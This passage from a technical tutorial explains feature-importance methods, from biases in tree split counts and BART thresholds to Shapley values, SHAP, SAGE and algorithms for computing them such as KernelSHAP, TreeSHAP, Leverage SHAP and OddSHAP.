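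Gini importance, a popular score, weights each split by how much it improves the fit. In the simulations by Strobl and colleagues, this score was even more biased than the plain count. Nembrini, König and Wright later published a correction in *The revival of the Gini importance?* (2018) that removes the bias and is almost as fast to compute.

BART's counts are biased in the same direction. Ye and Li report that its inclusion proportions are too low for relevant features with few values. BART proposes splits at random instead of searching for the best one, so the cause is probably different. A tree can split on a yes-or-no feature only once along any path, but it can split on a continuous feature several times.

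### Near-duplicates

If two features carry almost the same information, they divide the count between them. If X2 were an exact copy of X1 in the one-split forest and the software broke ties at random, the split shares would be 1/2, 1/2 and 0. X1 would lose a quarter of its share although its relationship with Y had not changed. If a procedure selects one of ten copies of an important feature each time, each copy has a frequency of about 10%. Stability selection with a threshold of 0.9 would reject all ten, although every model contains one of them.

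To avoid this problem, Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often the procedure selects at least one member of a set of related features. In the example with ten copies, that frequency is 100%. But the analyst has to decide beforehand which features belong together.

Correlation can also raise the count of a feature that adds nothing, as it does for X2. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) confirm in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* that tree-building favours correlated features. So when two features are correlated, a feature's count doesn't show whether it is important or whether the model needs it.

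### How high a count has to be

Large BART ensembles include many irrelevant features. Ensembles of 200 trees, the usual number for prediction, have far more splits than needed, and splitting on an irrelevant feature barely harms the fit. Chipman and colleagues therefore recommend using fewer trees to select features. They generated 500 rows with ten features, only five of which affected the outcome, and fitted ensembles of 10 to 200 trees. Smaller ensembles concentrated more of their splits on the five relevant features. However, very small ensembles predict poorly, and the algorithm that revises the trees can get stuck. In *Variable selection for BART* (2014), Bleich, Kapelner and colleagues settle on 20 trees as a compromise.

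Even with 20 trees, a high proportion is hard to define. Bleich and colleagues generated 250 rows with 40 features that had no relationship with the outcome. Each feature should have had about 1/40, or 2.5%, of the splits, but after 12,000 draws some proportions were still well above that and others well below. To find out why, they generated 100 such datasets and ran BART 50 times on each. The proportions varied much less between runs on the same dataset than between datasets, so the differences arose mainly because BART was fitting chance patterns in each dataset. They conclude that no fixed cut-off can work, and that an inclusion proportion is not the probability that a feature has a real effect.

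Their solution is to measure how high the proportions get by chance in the dataset at hand. The analyst shuffles the outcome column, fits BART again and records the proportions, and then repeats this many times. Shuffling the outcome breaks its relationship with every feature but preserves the correlations among the features. Bleich and colleagues compare three thresholds:

- The local threshold requires a feature's real proportion to exceed 95% of its own proportions from the shuffled data.
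- The global maximum threshold takes the highest proportion of any feature in each shuffled dataset, and requires the real proportion to exceed 95% of these maxima.
- An intermediate threshold requires the real proportion to exceed the feature's shuffled average by a certain number of standard deviations. That number is the same for all features and just large enough to cover 95% of the shuffled values of each.

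The choice of threshold can greatly affect how many features are selected. Bleich and colleagues searched about 40 candidate proteins for those that regulate one yeast gene. The local threshold selected four, the intermediate one two and the global maximum only one. Bleich and colleagues suggest that analysts who don't know how strict to be try all three thresholds and keep the one whose selected features best predict held-out data.

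Methods that set thresholds from shuffled outcomes also need a lot of computation. In Ye and Li's comparison, each required 60 BART fits, 10 on the real data and 50 on shuffled data. DART, a version of BART whose prior favours ensembles that use few features, requires only one fit. It selects every feature that occurs in at least half of the draws. But Ye and Li found that DART selected too many irrelevant features when the data had little noise. Because the rule ignores how many splits a feature has, it selected some that had only one to three splits per ensemble but occurred in more than half of the draws.

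Ye and Li propose using the raw number of splits on each feature rather than its share of all splits. Shares must add up to one, so every split on an irrelevant feature lowers the shares of the relevant ones. They fit the model ten times and record each feature's average number of splits and its rank. A clustering algorithm then divides the features into two groups, and the analyst keeps the group with the higher counts.

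They tested the method on 100 equations from physics, each with two to nine relevant features and 50 times as many irrelevant ones. They varied the sample size and noise level, and scored each method on the share of its selected features that were relevant and the share of relevant features it selected. The new method combined with DART had the best average score at every sample size and noise level.

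Ye and Li generated all the features independently, so their tests included no near-duplicates to divide the counts. Every equation had at least two relevant features, so they also did not test the case where no feature is related to the outcome. The clustering step would still select some features in that case, because it always produces two groups and keeps one of them, whereas a threshold from shuffled outcomes can select none.

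## Importance as a fair share: Shapley values

A feature's contribution to a model depends on which other features the model already has. In the earlier example, each coin is useless without the other. In the worked example, X1 adds 4 units of variance alone but only 0.76 once X2 is present.

Permutation and refitting measure what a feature contributes when all the others are present, and a simple correlation measures what it contributes when none are. Neither choice is obviously right. Shapley values average a feature's contribution over every possible set of other features and, unlike the other scores, always add up to the features' total contribution. They are also the only way to divide that total that meets four conditions most people find reasonable at first sight.

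### Shapley's game

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule to game theory in 1953. In his game, players can form coalitions. A value function v gives each coalition S the amount v(S) that its members can earn together without the other players, and v is 0 for the empty coalition. The problem is to decide how much each player should get when all of them cooperate. To apply this to a model, an analyst treats the features as the players. A coalition is then a set of features that the analyst treats as known, and v(S) might be the share of the outcome's variance that those features explain.

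*The Shapley value*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example with three players. Each earns nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 90, players 1 and 3 earn 80, players 2 and 3 earn 70, and all three earn 120. If they join in the order 1, 2, 3 and each takes the amount they add to the total, they get 0, 90 and 30. In the order 2, 1, 3, player 1 gets the 90 and player 2 gets nothing. No player has a special right to join second, so the Shapley value averages each player's amount over all six orders, which gives 45, 40 and 35. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

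With n players there are n! orders. If P is the set of players who come before player i in a given order, then

φi = (1/n!) · sum over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)].

Many orders make the same comparison. If a coalition S has s members, they can arrive before player i in s! different sequences, and the remaining players can arrive afterwards in (n − s − 1)! sequences. So the same value is also

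φi = sum over all coalitions S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

With three players, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other two alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

In the worked example, let v(S) be the variance in Y explained by the best prediction from the features in S. Alone, X1, X2 and X3 explain 4, 3.24 and 1 units, as before. Together, X1 and X2 explain 4, X1 and X3 explain 5, X2 and X3 explain 4.24, and all three explain 5.

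| Order of joining | X1 adds | X2 adds | X3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0.76 | 3.24 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0.76 | 3.24 | 1 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0.76 | 3.24 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.38 | 1.62 | 1 |

X3 adds 1 whenever it joins, because it is independent of the others. X1 and X2 can both explain the same 3.24 units, and whichever joins first is credited with them. Each joins before the other in half the orders, so each receives an average of 1.62. X1 is also credited with the 0.76 that only it can explain.

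Game theorists often assume that two separate coalitions earn at least as much by merging as they do apart. In such games, a player's Shapley value is never less than what the player could earn alone. The Shapley formula doesn't require this assumption, and features often break it. For example, the amounts X1 and X2 explain alone add up to 7.24 units, but together they explain only 4, so each gets less than it explains alone.

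### Why only one rule meets the conditions

The four conditions are:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the value of the full set of players.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- **Null player.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** If the values in one game are the sums of the values in two others, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those two.

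Shapley combined efficiency and the null-player condition into one, so his own list had three conditions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* sets them out.

Additivity is convenient when working with ensembles. For example, a feature's share of a bagged forest's prediction is the average of its shares in the individual trees' predictions.

The proof that only one rule meets all four conditions starts with a simple kind of game, in which a coalition earns an amount c if it includes every member of a particular group and nothing otherwise. Players outside the group never add anything, so they get 0. The group's members are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to c. The conditions therefore allow only one division, and in a group of three each member gets c/3.

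Every other game can be written as a sum of these simple games in exactly one way. A group's amount is its value in v minus the amounts for all the smaller groups inside it. In the worked example, the amounts are 4 for X1, 3.24 for X2 and 1 for X3. The pair X1 and X2 has the amount 4 − 4 − 3.24 = −3.24, because together they explain 3.24 less than the sum of what they explain separately. All other groups have an amount of 0. By additivity, a feature's share is the sum of its shares in the simple games, so X1 gets 4 − 1.62 = 2.38 and X2 gets 3.24 − 1.62 = 1.62, as in the table.

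The lecture notes point out that all the conditions are necessary. Dropping any one of them lets in other rules, and some of those are familiar:

| Condition dropped | A rule that meets the other three | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Each feature gets what it adds when it joins last | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |
| Symmetry | The features always join in the order X1, X2, X3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Null player | Every feature gets an equal share | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
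| Additivity | Each group's amount is divided in proportion to what its members explain alone | 2.21 | 1.79 | 1 |

A feature's refitting score is what the feature adds when it joins last. An analyst who prefers refitting scores therefore gives up efficiency and can no longer read the scores as shares of a total.

Additivity is the hardest condition to defend, and critics concentrate on it, but Young (1982) showed in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* that it can be replaced. He kept efficiency and symmetry and added strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if the player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same from one game to another. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these three conditions. The null-player condition follows from them, because a player who never adds anything makes the same contributions as in a game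 where every coalition earns 0, and in that game everybody's share is 0.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the original conditions only have to hold for the game itself, for versions of it with some players missing, and for sums and differences of these. This largely answers another objection, that the conditions compare the game at hand with games that nobody is playing.

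The lecture notes also give a condition by the economist Roger Myerson that is easier to picture. For any two players, removing either one must change the other's share by the same amount. If an analyst deleted X2, X1's share would rise from 2.38 to 4. Deleting X1 instead would raise X2's share from 1.62 to 3.24. Both increases are 1.62. Among rules that divide the whole total, only the Shapley value satisfies this condition in every game.

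### From regression to single predictions

Statisticians had a separate reason to average over orders: when features are correlated, the amount by which one of them raises R² in a regression depends on which features the analyst entered before it. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold averaged this increase over all orders of entry in a 1980 textbook, and Lipovetsky and Conklin connected the approach to game theory in 2001. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes Lipovetsky and Conklin's method as requiring a linear model for every combination of features. Ten features require 1,024 regressions, and twenty require more than a million.

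In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the same rule to explain single predictions. Here the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for one row and its average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, explain how the later version of the method avoids retraining. It fills in absent features with values from the training data and uses a sample of the possible comparisons instead of all of them. Datta, Sen and Zick independently proposed a nearly identical procedure in 2016.

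Lundberg and Lee's own contribution was SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. For a row x, they let the value of a coalition be the average prediction given the features in it:

v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS].

The SHAP values φ1 to φn are the Shapley values of this game. If φ0 is the average prediction over all rows, then

f(x) = φ0 + φ1 + … + φn.

This definition uses conditional sampling. To make the calculation manageable, Lundberg and Lee assume that the features are independent, which turns conditional sampling into marginal sampling. People now use the name SHAP for both versions.

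They also noticed that six existing methods explain a prediction by a sum of this form, with one term per feature. One of them is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's predictions around a single row. Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The terms add up to the model's prediction for the row.
- **Missingness.** An input that is absent from the original row, such as a word that does not occur in a text, gets a score of 0.
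- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features, its score does not fall.

Local accuracy is efficiency applied to one prediction, and consistency is Young's strong monotonicity. Lundberg and Lee conclude that only Shapley values have all three properties, and that LIME's usual settings break local accuracy, consistency or both. Their result also needs symmetry, which they treat as redundant, because a rule that adds the features in one fixed order, the same for every model, has the three properties as they state them.

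The result also takes the value function as given. It shows how to divide the payoffs, but not how to decide what a model predicts when some features are absent. According to Sarpong and Commey, the value function is often the most consequential choice in this family of methods.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in the same way. In one puzzle, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They asked 30 people how much each symptom contributes to a score of 2. The Shapley values are 1 and 1. In the other puzzle, three men are paid one dollar for each question that the best of them got right. They got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5. The researchers asked 52 people to divide the money among the three men. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed much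 more closely with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. This gives some support to Shapley values as an account of fair division, though two puzzles with at most three players are much simpler than a credit model with fifty features.

### One prediction in the worked example

For the row (1, 1, 1), the model f = 2·x1 + x3 predicts 3. The average prediction is 0, so there are 3 units to divide. Under marginal sampling, an absent feature averages 0 whatever the known features are. Learning that X1 is 1 therefore raises the average prediction by 2 in every order, learning X2 never changes it, and learning X3 raises it by 1. The SHAP values are 2, 0 and 1.

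Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model under marginal sampling, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value in the row and its average value. For the row (−1, 1, 1), the scores would be −2, 0 and 1. The negative score means that X1 lowered this prediction.

X2 gets nothing here, although it got 1.62 units of the explained variance, because the two games treat absent features differently. In the variance game, a coalition that contains X2 but not X1 can use X2 to predict the part of Y that comes from X1. Under marginal sampling it can't, because the analyst draws values of X1 without regard to X2. The games also have different payoffs, since one divides a single prediction and the other divides performance over many rows, but that isn't the cause. If the analyst measures performance with marginal sampling, the shares become 4, 0 and 1, so X2 still gets nothing.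 Conditional sampling would give X2 some credit for the single prediction.

A score for one prediction also depends on what the prediction is compared with. Instead of averaging over the data, an analyst can replace absent features with values from one reference row, an option that Sarpong and Commey list as a third common value function. With (0, 0, 0) as the reference, the scores for (1, 1, 1) are again 2, 0 and 1. With (1, 0, 0) they are 0, 0 and 1, because X1 has the same value in both rows and so contributes nothing to the difference between their predictions. A rejected applicant might reasonably want to be compared with a typical successful applicant instead of the average applicant.

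### Three global summaries that people confuse

**Mean absolute SHAP value.** The analyst computes SHAP values for many rows and averages their absolute values for each feature. In the worked example, with marginal sampling, this gives 1.60 for X1, 0 for X2 and 0.80 for X3. These numbers measure how far each feature typically moves the prediction, in the prediction's units. Their sum, 2.39, has no particular meaning.

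Ewald and colleagues warn that this average ignores the true outcomes. If we replaced the outcomes in the example with random numbers unrelated to the features, the model would be worthless, but its predictions would stay the same, so the mean absolute SHAP values would still be 1.60, 0 and 0.80.

**Shares of performance.** Covert and colleagues call their version SAGE, for Shapley additive global importance. The value of a coalition is the amount by which its features reduce the loss:

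v(S) = (average loss of the mean prediction) − (average loss of the model when it knows only the features in S).

SAGE values are the Shapley values of this game, and they add up to the model's total gain over always predicting the average. If the random outcomes had a mean of 0, the values under marginal sampling would be −4, 0 and −1. The negative values mean that relying on X1 and X3 makes the predictions worse. By additivity, SAGE values also equal the average of SHAP values computed for the loss on each row, but Covert and colleagues found that computing them this way took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs as their own method.

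Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional sampling, but their program uses marginal sampling to save computation. They acknowledge that this changes what the scores mean. With conditional sampling, two features that determine each other exactly get equal scores, and the scores stay the same whether a biologist records gene counts or their logarithms. With marginal sampling, the scores reflect more of how the model works and less of the information in each feature. In the worked example, conditional sampling gives scores of 2.38, 1.62 and 1, while marginal sampling gives 4, 0 and 1.

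SAGE can find faulty data because it uses the outcomes. Covert and colleagues took a model trained on a bank's marketing records and added one to every month number in a test set. The month's SAGE value was much lower than on the correct data, identifying the month as the source of the errors. They ran the same kind of check with call lengths recorded in seconds or hours instead of minutes.

They also tested whether the summed scores of the features in a subset predict how well a new model performs with only those features. They trained models on several thousand subsets of each of five datasets. For SAGE, the correlation between total score and performance ranged from 0.49 on images of handwritten digits to 0.99 on the bank data. Refitting scores failed on the digits, with a correlation of −0.45, because deleting one pixel hardly affects a retrained model. But the correlation for ordinary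 permutation importance was within 0.003 of SAGE's on all five datasets. So an analyst who mainly wants to choose a good subset of features gains little from SAGE, whose advantage is that its scores are shares of a known total.

**Shares of explained variance.** Here a coalition's value is the variance explained by the best possible prediction from its features, as in the table of orders. Like the measure of Williamson and colleagues, this value doesn't depend on any one fitted model. Covert and colleagues prove that SAGE, with conditional sampling and squared error, gives the same shares if the fitted model is the best possible one. In the equivalent result for models that predict class probabilities, the loss is logarithmic and the shares divide up the reduction in uncertainty about the class.

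SAGE values and shares of explained variance differ when the model is imperfect. Suppose an analyst in the worked example had overlooked X3 and fitted f = 2·x1. With conditional sampling, the SAGE values would be 2.38, 1.62 and 0, because X3 adds nothing to this model's performance. The shares of explained variance would still be 2.38, 1.62 and 1.

| Summary for f = 2·x1 + x3 | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
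|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value, marginal sampling | 1.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.39 |
| SAGE, marginal sampling | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| SAGE, conditional sampling | 2.38 | 1.62 | 1 | 5 |
| Share of explained variance | 2.38 | 1.62 | 1 | 5 |

### How interactions are divided

The Shapley value splits whatever a group produces jointly equally among its members. The two coins are worth 0.5 together, so each gets 0.25. If the outcome is whether three coins show an odd number of heads, each coin gets a third of 0.5. The scores therefore add up to the model's gain, whereas the permutation scores added up to twice the gain for two coins and three times the gain for three.

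Equal division can hide how features interact. In the sickness puzzle, each symptom gets 1 point, although neither ever changes the score by 1. Either symptom raises the score by 5 if the patient doesn't have the other and lowers it by 3 if the patient does, and the share of 1 is the average of these two changes.

An interaction index gives the joint part separately. For players i and j, and a coalition S that contains neither of them, the interaction is

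v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The Shapley interaction index averages this over all such coalitions, with weights like those in the Shapley formula. For the two symptoms it is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. For the two coins it is 0.5, because they are useful only together. In the variance game it is 0 for both pairs that include X3 and −3.24 for X1 and X2, equal in size to the information they share. X1 can account for 4 alone but gets only 2.38 because it loses half of that shared information.

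The interaction index can also distinguish models that have the same Shapley values. Suppose two independent features have mean 0, and compare the models x1·x2 and 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 at the row (1, 1). Both models predict 1, and each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both. The interaction index is 1 for the product and 0 for the sum. The difference matters to someone asking what would happen if x1 fell to 0, because the product would then predict 0 and the sum 0.5.

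Covert and colleagues note that Shapley values also give the best approximation to the whole value function by a sum of one term per feature, if the errors for different coalitions have particular weights. Such a sum leaves out interactions. Adding an index for every pair of features recovers some of them but makes the report longer. Ten features have ten Shapley values and 45 pairs, and a complete account would need 1,023 numbers, one for each group of features.

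## How Shapley values are computed

A model with d features has 2^d coalitions, and the exact formula for Shapley values uses the value of every one. If the analyst fills in absent features from 100 rows of data, each coalition's value is an average over 100 runs of the model. The times below assume a computer that runs the model a million times a second.

| Features | Coalitions | Time for an exact answer |
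|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 30 hours |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁸ years |

Analysts therefore estimate the values from a sample of coalitions, or use a shortcut that works for one kind of model. They usually measure the computation required by the number of evaluations. Finding the value of one coalition counts as one evaluation, even if it takes many model runs.

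### Random orders

The simplest estimate averages each feature's contribution over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. With 30 features, each order needs 29 new evaluations, because the empty and full coalitions are the same every time. A thousand orders need about 29,000 evaluations, compared with about a billion to evaluate every coalition.

The typical error in a feature's estimated Shapley value is the standard deviation of its contribution across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the worked example, with explained variance as the payoff, X1 adds 4 if it joins before X2 and 0.76 if it joins after, so the standard deviation is 1.62. X1's true value is 2.38, and an estimate from 100 orders is typically off by 0.16. Reducing that error to 0.016 takes 10,000 orders. X3 adds 1 in every order, so a single order gives its value exactly. The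 estimates always add up to the right total because the contributions within each order do.

### KernelSHAP

When features are added in a random order, each evaluation affects the scores of only two features, the one just added and the one added next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, uses each evaluation for all the features. It relies on the result that Shapley values are the per-feature scores whose sums best approximate the coalition values. Charnes and colleagues proved this in 1988, and *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) gives a self-contained proof.

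Finding this approximation is a regression problem in which every coalition is a data point. Coalition values are measured from the value of the empty coalition. The Shapley values are the scores that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, provided that all the scores together add up to the value of the full coalition. If C(d, s) is the number of coalitions with s of the d features, the weight of each such coalition is

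w(s) = 1 / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)].

With the three features of the worked example, all six partial coalitions have a weight of 1/6. The Shapley values 2.38, 1.62 and 1 match the values of {X3} and {X1, X2} exactly and miss the other four by 1.62 each, so the squared errors add up to 10.5. The scores 4, 0 and 1 match four coalitions exactly but miss the other two by 3.24 each, which doubles the total to 21. No other scores that add up to 5 give a smaller total than the Shapley values.

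KernelSHAP solves this regression on a sample of coalitions, drawn with probabilities proportional to their weights. It therefore draws very small and very large coalitions far more often than uniform sampling would. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 1/90, while a coalition of five has a weight of 1/6,300. The 20 coalitions with one or nine features make up only 2% of all coalitions but 39% of the draws.

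The smallest and largest coalitions matter because the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, and there are few coalitions of these sizes to share it. With ten features, the single comparison that adds a feature to an empty coalition gets a weight of 1/10, while the 126 comparisons that add it to a coalition of four share a weight of 1/10. Even so, Musco and Witter describe KernelSHAP's exact probabilities as a heuristic choice.

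The SHAP software adds two refinements. Whenever it draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, meaning the coalition of all the other features. When it has enough evaluations to cover every coalition of a given size, it evaluates them all instead of drawing at random, which can repeat coalitions.

### TreeSHAP

An exact method for decision trees avoids doubling the running time with each added feature. This is useful because tree models can be more accurate than the alternatives. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), boosted trees outperformed linear models and neural networks on three medical datasets. One of the boosted-tree models, which predicts deaths among participants in a US health survey, had 6,765 trees and 79 features, which form about 6 × 10²³ coalitions.

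TreeSHAP, presented in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018), computes Shapley values for tree ensembles. Because Shapley values are additive across trees, the algorithm can handle the trees one at a time and add up the scores.

To find the value of a coalition, the algorithm sends the row down the tree. If a split uses a feature in the coalition, the row takes the branch that matches its value for that feature. Otherwise, it goes down both branches, with its weight divided in proportion to the number of training rows that took each one. The coalition's value is the weighted average of the predictions at the leaves the row reaches. Doing this separately for every coalition would still take exponential time.

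TreeSHAP sends all the coalitions down the tree together. Suppose the tree splits on age, the row being explained goes left, and 40% of the training rows at that split went left. Every coalition that contains age passes its whole weight to the left branch, and every coalition without age passes 40% of its weight there. Coalitions that differ only in features the path has not yet split on behave identically, so the algorithm keeps a running total for each coalition size instead of listing every coalition. It groups them by size because the Shapley weights depend on size. If a path splits on age again, the algorithm undoes the earlier age split and then applies the combined one. At each leaf, it calculates how much each feature on the path contributed.

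Direct calculation takes time proportional to T·L·2^M for a model with T trees, at most L leaves per tree and M features. TreeSHAP takes time proportional to T·L·D², where D is the maximum tree depth. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features, that is about 100 million basic steps instead of 10³⁶, and Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from such a model in 0.08 seconds. They also compute pairwise interactions by running TreeSHAP twice for each feature, once with the feature fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent, which takes time proportional to T·L·D²·M.

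The version just described is called path-dependent. It needs no data beyond the row counts that the trees already store. Lundberg and colleagues presented it as conditional sampling, but Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, show with six rows of data that it is not. The two features are yes-or-no:

| X1 | X2 | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
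| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

When X2 = 0 is known and X1 is absent, conditional sampling gives X1 = 0 a weight of 2/3, because two of the three rows with X2 = 0 have X1 = 0. But if the tree splits on X1 first, the algorithm divides the weight in proportion to the row counts at that split, which still include the rows with X2 = 1. Half of all rows have X1 = 0, so the weight is 1/2. If the tree split on X2 first, the algorithm would give the correct 2/3. Two trees that make the same predictions for every input can therefore get different scores because their splits are in a different order.

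The second version uses marginal sampling, filling in absent features from a background dataset. It computes scores against one background row at a time and then averages them. In *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, Laberge and Pequignot (2022) give the first detailed proof that this method works and note that the SHAP software uses it by default whenever the user supplies a background dataset.

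At many splits in a tree, the row being explained and the background row go the same way, so it makes no difference there whether the feature is known. Laberge and Pequignot prove that features that never change the payoff can be left out without affecting the other features' scores, so the calculation for each path can ignore them. The scores no longer depend on how the splits are arranged, but the computation time grows with the number of background rows.

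### Which models have a fast exact method

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows as a power of the problem's size, as TreeSHAP's does, rather than exponentially. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. #P-hard problems are thought to be even harder because they involve counting solutions instead of finding one.

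Van den Broeck and colleagues start with independent features, for which marginal and conditional sampling give the same result. They prove that computing SHAP values is then exactly as hard as computing the model's average prediction. The average is easy to get from the SHAP values, which add up to the difference between the prediction and that average. To get the SHAP values from averages, they compute the average under several altered sets of feature probabilities and solve a system of linear equations for the total value of the coalitions of each size.

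The average prediction is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. Computing it is #P-hard for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve to get a probability. This is because, with suitable weights, anyone who could compute the average could also count how many subsets of a list of numbers add up to half the total. Neural networks with sigmoid units include logistic regression as a special case, so they are at least as hard. For logistic regression, an analyst can avoid the problem by explaining the weighted sum, which is the log-odds, instead of the probability.

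When features are correlated, conditional sampling becomes hard even for a model that simply returns one of its inputs, as Van den Broeck and colleagues prove. If the analyst takes the dataset itself as the distribution, computing the average prediction takes only one pass through the rows, but computing conditional SHAP values is #P-hard. So no correction to path-dependent TreeSHAP could make it compute these values both exactly and quickly, unless every problem in #P can be solved quickly, which almost no one expects.

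Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, show that marginal sampling, by contrast, stays fast for trees and linear regression under a broad family of distributions with correlated features. They also find that computing exact values is tractable for tree ensembles that add up or average numbers, but hard for those whose trees vote to choose the output class.

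| Model | Independent features | Dataset, marginal sampling | Dataset, conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single trees, ensembles that output a number | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that output a class by vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values is computationally hard even when a single reference row replaces the background data, the simplest way to fill in absent features. Musco and Witter point out that approximating the values with a guaranteed error below a fixed percentage of each value is also NP-hard.

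### Better estimates from the same number of evaluations

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, keeps KernelSHAP's regression but changes which coalitions it samples. In statistics, the leverage of a data point measures how much the fitted regression depends on it, and sampling by leverage is a standard way to approximate a large regression. Computing leverages for 2^d coalitions would normally take far too long, but Musco and Witter prove that here a coalition's leverage is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of the same size. The program can therefore pick a size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. With 100 features, coalitions of size 1 or 99 make up about 2% of the draws, compared with nearly 20% in KernelSHAP.

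They prove that the number of evaluations needed for the scores to fit the regression to a given accuracy grows roughly as d·log d, only slightly faster than the number of features d. The resulting limit on the error in the scores themselves is looser when a sum of one score per feature fits the coalition values badly, as it does when features interact strongly. No comparable guarantee existed for KernelSHAP at the time, though Chen and colleagues proved one in 2025.

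To measure the errors, Musco and Witter trained boosted trees on eight datasets and computed the true values with TreeSHAP. They report the squared error relative to the squared size of the scores, so 0.01 means the errors are about a tenth as large as the scores. With ten evaluations per feature on census data, the average was 0.060 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.010 for the refined version in the SHAP software and 0.004 for Leverage SHAP. Across datasets, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the error of the refined version, with reductions ranging from 29% on the health survey to 92% on Californian house prices. Evaluating complements cut the error by a factor of about four or more, a larger reduction than the new probabilities produced.

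Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why complements help so much. Let P be the features that come before feature i in some order, and R the features that come after it. In this order, i adds v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P). In the reverse order, it adds v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R). The two contributions add up to

[v(P ∪ {i}) − v(R)] + [v(R ∪ {i}) − v(P)].

Each bracket contains the value of a coalition minus the value of its complement. Shapley values therefore depend only on these differences, and anything the two values have in common cancels out. In the worked example, one order and its reverse give X1 contributions of 4 and 0.76, which average to exactly 2.38.

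OddSHAP fits only the part of the value function that doesn't cancel out of the Shapley values. KernelSHAP's regression has one term per feature. OddSHAP adds terms for groups of features, each of which is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of group members in the coalition is even or odd. If a group has an even number of members, its term is the same for a coalition and its complement, so OddSHAP can leave it out. That still leaves 161,700 groups of three among 100 features. OddSHAP finds the few that matter by fitting boosted trees to the sampled coalition values before it runs the regression.

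RegressionMSR, which Witter and colleagues published in 2025, also fits boosted trees to the coalition values. It uses a fast exact method to compute the Shapley values of the fitted trees and takes these as a first estimate. Because the trees never match the value function perfectly, this estimate would still contain error however many coalitions the analyst sampled. RegressionMSR therefore estimates the Shapley values of the difference between the value function and the trees' predictions, and adds them to the first estimate. By additivity, the Shapley values of the trees and of this difference sum to those of the value function.

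Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators on eight problems, with about 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives average squared errors for four of the problems as a percentage of the error from random orders.

| Problem (features) | Leverage SHAP | Fitted substitute, no correction | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a small language model (14) | 12% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
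| Cancer data (30) | 29% | 382% | 273% | 4% |
| Health survey (79) | 18% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Crime data (101) | 28% | 196% | 21% | 5% |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight problems (1.5), followed by RegressionMSR (2.6). On the cancer data, however, another method had a smaller error, and Fumagalli and colleagues claim the lead for OddSHAP only at larger budgets. The cancer results also show that a fitted substitute can increase the error, even with the correction.

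### Guaranteed bounds for neural networks

All these estimators can be wrong by an unknown amount. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the error is hard to check for neural networks, because researchers test estimators on tiny networks or on trees, where exact values are available. Musco and Witter, for example, used trees. An estimator that does well in these tests may do worse on a large network.

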